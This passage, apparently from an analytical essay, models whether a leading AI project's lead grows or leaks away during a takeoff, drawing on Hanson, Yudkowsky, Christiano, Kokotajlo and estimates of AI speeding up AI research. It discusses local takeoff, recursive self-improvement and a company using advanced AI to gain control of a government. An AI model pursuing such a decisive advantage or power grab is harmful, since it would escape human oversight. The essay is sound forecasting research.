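A company can also stay modestly ahead without a takeoff by finding new insights as the old ones leak. If it adds n to x every year, on top of whatever its rival finds, x settles at n/(s − b) as long as s is larger than b. A tenfold insight every two years gives n = 1.15, and with b = 0.5 the average lead settles at about 3.7-fold. We therefore can't infer how fast spillovers are from a steady lag like the one between open and closed models, because it could come from fast spillovers and frequent new insights or from slow spillovers and few new insights.

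### What past transitions suggest

Hanson expected strong spillovers because he thought information had leaked more in the farming and industrial transitions than in earlier ones. In 2008 he estimated that the human economy had doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. In the model, b jumped at each transition because early adopters grew far faster than everyone else, but s also rose.

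The fixed-lag formula suggests another reason industry spread: Britain kept its textile technology to itself for a long time, but grew too slowly in that time to leave everyone behind. To protect the technology, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about 19 years after Richard Arkwright built the original in England. Even at 2% growth a year, which is faster than Britain was growing then, an economy becomes less than 1.5 times as large in 19 years.

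Farming fits this explanation too. It took more than 4,000 years to spread from the Near East to Britain. If farming economies doubled every 900 years, that delay was long enough for over four doublings, or about a twentyfold lead. Studies of ancient DNA since the debate have found that farming reached most of Europe with migrants from what is now Turkey, whose descendants largely replaced the local foragers. Hanson was right that farming spread widely, but in Europe the farmers spread along with their knowledge.

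If the economy doubled every week to every month after the next transition, as Hanson expected, a four-month lag would span 4 to 17 doublings. For that takeoff to be distributed, lags would have to shrink to a few weeks at most. They might, but the history of industry doesn't show that they would, because a lag of decades was short enough to keep that takeoff distributed.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked why the country with the most knowledge isn't already far ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. But our ancestors kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because chimpanzees couldn't get the genes for better brains. In the model, s was close to zero between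 the two species, so even a small positive b was enough for the lead to keep growing.

Yudkowsky described two extreme scenarios. In the local one, a few secretive projects have incompatible designs, and one of them finds a basic algorithmic improvement and doesn't share it. Its AI improves so sharply towards the end that a rival only seven days behind can't catch up. For a seven-day lead to amount to even a sixteenfold advantage, capability would have to double every 42 hours. The global scenario resembles the distributed takeoff he had sketched in 2008. In it, an AI gains more by selling an innovation to all the others than by using it alone, much as a novelist gains more by selling a book than by keeping it. Laggards also grow faster, because catching up is easy.

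He leaned towards the local scenario mostly because he expected very large returns from an AI using its abilities to improve itself. He pointed out that if a trick made an AI superintelligent within five seconds, no rival would happen to find the trick in the same five seconds. That is surely true, though he himself called the example implausibly extreme. It shows that a large enough b would overwhelm any spillovers, which Hanson could accept without believing that b will ever be that large.

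Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone has an AI capable of explosive growth, many people will have slightly worse AIs that have already sped up the economy. A leader would start with a small lead over rivals that are growing fast themselves. In the model, x then starts small, which with b = 3 mainly delays the growth of the lead. A 1.5-fold lead takes about 13 months to become tenfold, and a 1.1-fold lead about two years. The delay gives rivals more chances to find their own insight and overtake the leader, but it doesn't prevent a local takeoff if b stays above s.

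Christiano's doubts were mainly about companies. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in his review, Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight the United States, because advanced AI might help it gain control of the government through lobbying and activism.

### Acceleration alone is not enough

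If everyone grows at the same exponential rate, no one's relative size changes, so a leader doesn't pull further ahead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that if a country's growth rate instead rises with the size of its economy, the country in front pulls away and could eventually produce over 99% of the world's output. The paper doesn't consider whether other countries would stop the leader by force, and it concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only if it tried hard to do so.

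The acceleration a leader in AI research needs can be quantified. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls an acceleration self-sustaining if better algorithms raise the growth rate of algorithms while outside inputs, such as human labour and training computation, stay the same. Let ε be the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when existing algorithms become 1% better. The growth rate is that flow divided by the current level of algorithms, so it rises by (ε − 1)%, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if ε is above 1.

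Now compare two projects with the same inputs, whose algorithms improve at a yearly rate v. (If efficiency triples every year, v is ln 3, or 1.1.) A leader whose algorithms are slightly better grows faster in proportion to ε − 1, which gives

b = (ε − 1)·v

If ε is below 1, b is negative. The leader has already used up the easier improvements, so its lead shrinks even if nothing leaks. If ε is a little above 1, the whole field accelerates, but spillovers still close the gap. The lead grows only if

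ε > 1 + s/v

Acceleration can therefore sustain itself even in a distributed takeoff. How much stronger the feedback must be for takeoff to be local depends on whether spillovers speed up along with research. The table assumes that s is 1.39 at today's rate of progress.

| Algorithmic efficiency grows each year by | ε needed if spillovers keep their present speed | ε needed if spillovers speed up in step |
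|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 times | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Faster progress gives the leader no extra advantage if followers' learning speeds up as much as the leader's research does. But if leaks and imitation stay at a human pace, a feedback loop that is too weak for a local takeoff today could be enough once progress is very fast.

The formula includes only the feedback from algorithms to research. A leader may also earn more money, buy more chips and attract better staff, all of which would raise b.

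### Measured feedback from AI research on AI

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a rough estimate of how strong the feedback from AI capability to research productivity must be to sustain itself, measuring capability in points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper assumes that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. That efficiency gain raises capability by about 0.065 points. Each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% (1% divided by 0.065).

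The best available figure is lower, at about 9% a point. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A gain of 9% a point, compounded over those 16 points, is about fourfold.

In terms of Fermi's reactor, one extra point of capability leads to about 0.6 further points (6.5 × 0.09), which lead to about 0.35 more, and the total settles at around 2.4 points. A leader would benefit somewhat from this feedback, but ε is below 1 on these numbers, so the research loop alone wouldn't enlarge a lead even if nothing leaked.

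Different inputs could easily change the result. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain were twofold, the feedback would be only about 4% a point. But the 9% is an average, and AI probably helped research more late in the period than early on. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. The calculation also combines a survey from the launch of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with another model's score.

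The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper takes its rate of algorithmic progress from Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of 3x a year, but also cites a 2026 estimate of 10x a year that covers more of the process of building a model. At 10x, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the current 9% is already enough. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold, the threshold rises again. Research effort at OpenAI probably has grown that fast, since the company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

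In a short note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, two of the paper's authors call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR (2026)). This seems a fair reading of the numbers. The estimate of 9% is some evidence that a takeoff isn't already under way, but we can infer little from it about 2027.

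In a more direct measure of automation, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company has not found a sustained doubling of its rate of AI progress, but the two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, all the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take over at least half the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so the 26% figure may be off, but a rise that large in six months is harder to dismiss.

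Other evidence points the same way but doesn't show how large the effect is. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Good choices speed up research only if there is enough computation to carry them out, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on how much computation limits research.

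None of these figures measures b. To measure it, researchers would need to know how much faster a company improves its next model because its current model is better than a rival's. Companies could provide useful data from experiments that give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one.

### Spurts and rounds of improvement

Even if b rises above s, it may not stay there for long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes growth spurts in which AI improves some algorithms quickly and others hardly at all. Suppose a model needs two processes whose computing costs add up, so that

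1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and AI can improve only A₂. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A is 0.5. However much the AI improves A₂, A can never exceed 1. The leader's spurt gives it at most a twofold gain, and a follower that goes through the same spurt four months later gets the same gain. For four months the leader has an advantage that it may or may not be able to use, and then the two are level again.

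The spurt could also be confined to certain abilities. According to the paper, an acceleration is more likely in tasks where success is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A company could then be far ahead at writing efficient code while remaining close to its rivals in most commercial work. That advantage would matter much more if the code led to the next general insight.

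Some models of an intelligence explosion predict that capability will go to infinity on a definite date. In the simplest case, capability is proportional to 1/T, where T is the time left until that date. A follower with a lag of L reaches its own explosion L later, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

1 + L/T

With a lag of four months, this ratio is 1.3 when the leader has a year left, 5 when it has a month left, and about 120 when it has a day left. Any lag, even five seconds, eventually produces an unlimited lead.

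*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than such models suggest, because improvement happens in rounds. An AI has to design a successor, which must then be trained and tested before the next round can start. However large the gain from each round, capability stays finite after any finite number of rounds. It can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit before then. An endless series of rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would fit into two years, but if they lasted 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit. Training takes time, so the rounds will probably reach some minimum length. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and the paper warns that a project's lead over a rival a few months behind could widen.

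The length of a round also affects how long a follower has to catch up. If a round takes six months and the follower is four months behind, the leader is one generation ahead for four months of every six and level with its rival for the other two. If a round takes one week, the same lag puts the leader 17 generations ahead. With long rounds, a local takeoff therefore requires a single generation to make an enormous difference.

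A newer technique may let a leader get more out of each generation of models. In a November 2026 essay for Forethought, James Tillman writes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 probably stopped improving once they used more computation on a task than they had used in training. Some newer models, he says, keep improving well beyond that point. He thinks companies began to master this technique only in the preceding year, and perhaps only in some fields.

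A company could then use a huge amount of computation on one valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient training algorithm, without having trained its model on many problems of that size. This could raise b for a leader with plenty of chips. It could also help a well-funded follower, since a slightly worse model with a hundred times the computation might find the same algorithm first.

### Whether leaks will speed up too

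Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did, because employees would still be human and companies would still use much the same internet. He added that automation might even reduce leaks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that spying and leaks will fall sharply once AIs hold all the important knowledge, and expects a leader's AIs to be good at preventing cyberattacks.

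That argument is plausible for staff movement, but a single theft of the model's weights could still undo the leader's secrecy, and followers' own AIs would probably help them imitate the leader faster. After the correction in his review, Kokotajlo still thought slow leaks would help a leader, but was unsure whether they would offset the automatic shrinking of its lead, measured in time.

The routes add up in the model, so closing one can matter a lot. Suppose public information and products account for 1.0 of the total s of 1.39, and staff movement and theft account for the other 0.39. (These shares are invented, since nobody has measured them.) If the leader stops publishing and selling, s falls to 0.39, and spillovers alone would take 21 months to halve the lead instead of six. With b = 0.5, the lead would then grow instead of shrinking, but x would take more than six years to double.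 Secrecy can preserve a lead when feedback is weak, but only strong feedback can turn that lead into a local takeoff within a year or two.

The leader would also lose income by withdrawing its products, which could lower b. Kokotajlo thought investors or governments might fund this for about five years. In the takeoff he imagined in 2019, the leading companies "go quiet" early on and hoard what they find, while still benefiting from public research.

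Governments could instead try to raise s. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and many co-authors to delay superintelligence, proposes something like this. The United States and China would become very open about their AI research to prevent a race. In 2013, Yudkowsky considered the opposite policy. He thought local and global takeoff might be balanced closely enough that a well-funded, well-intentioned project could deliberately gain a decisive research lead, even in a world where takeoff would otherwise have been global.
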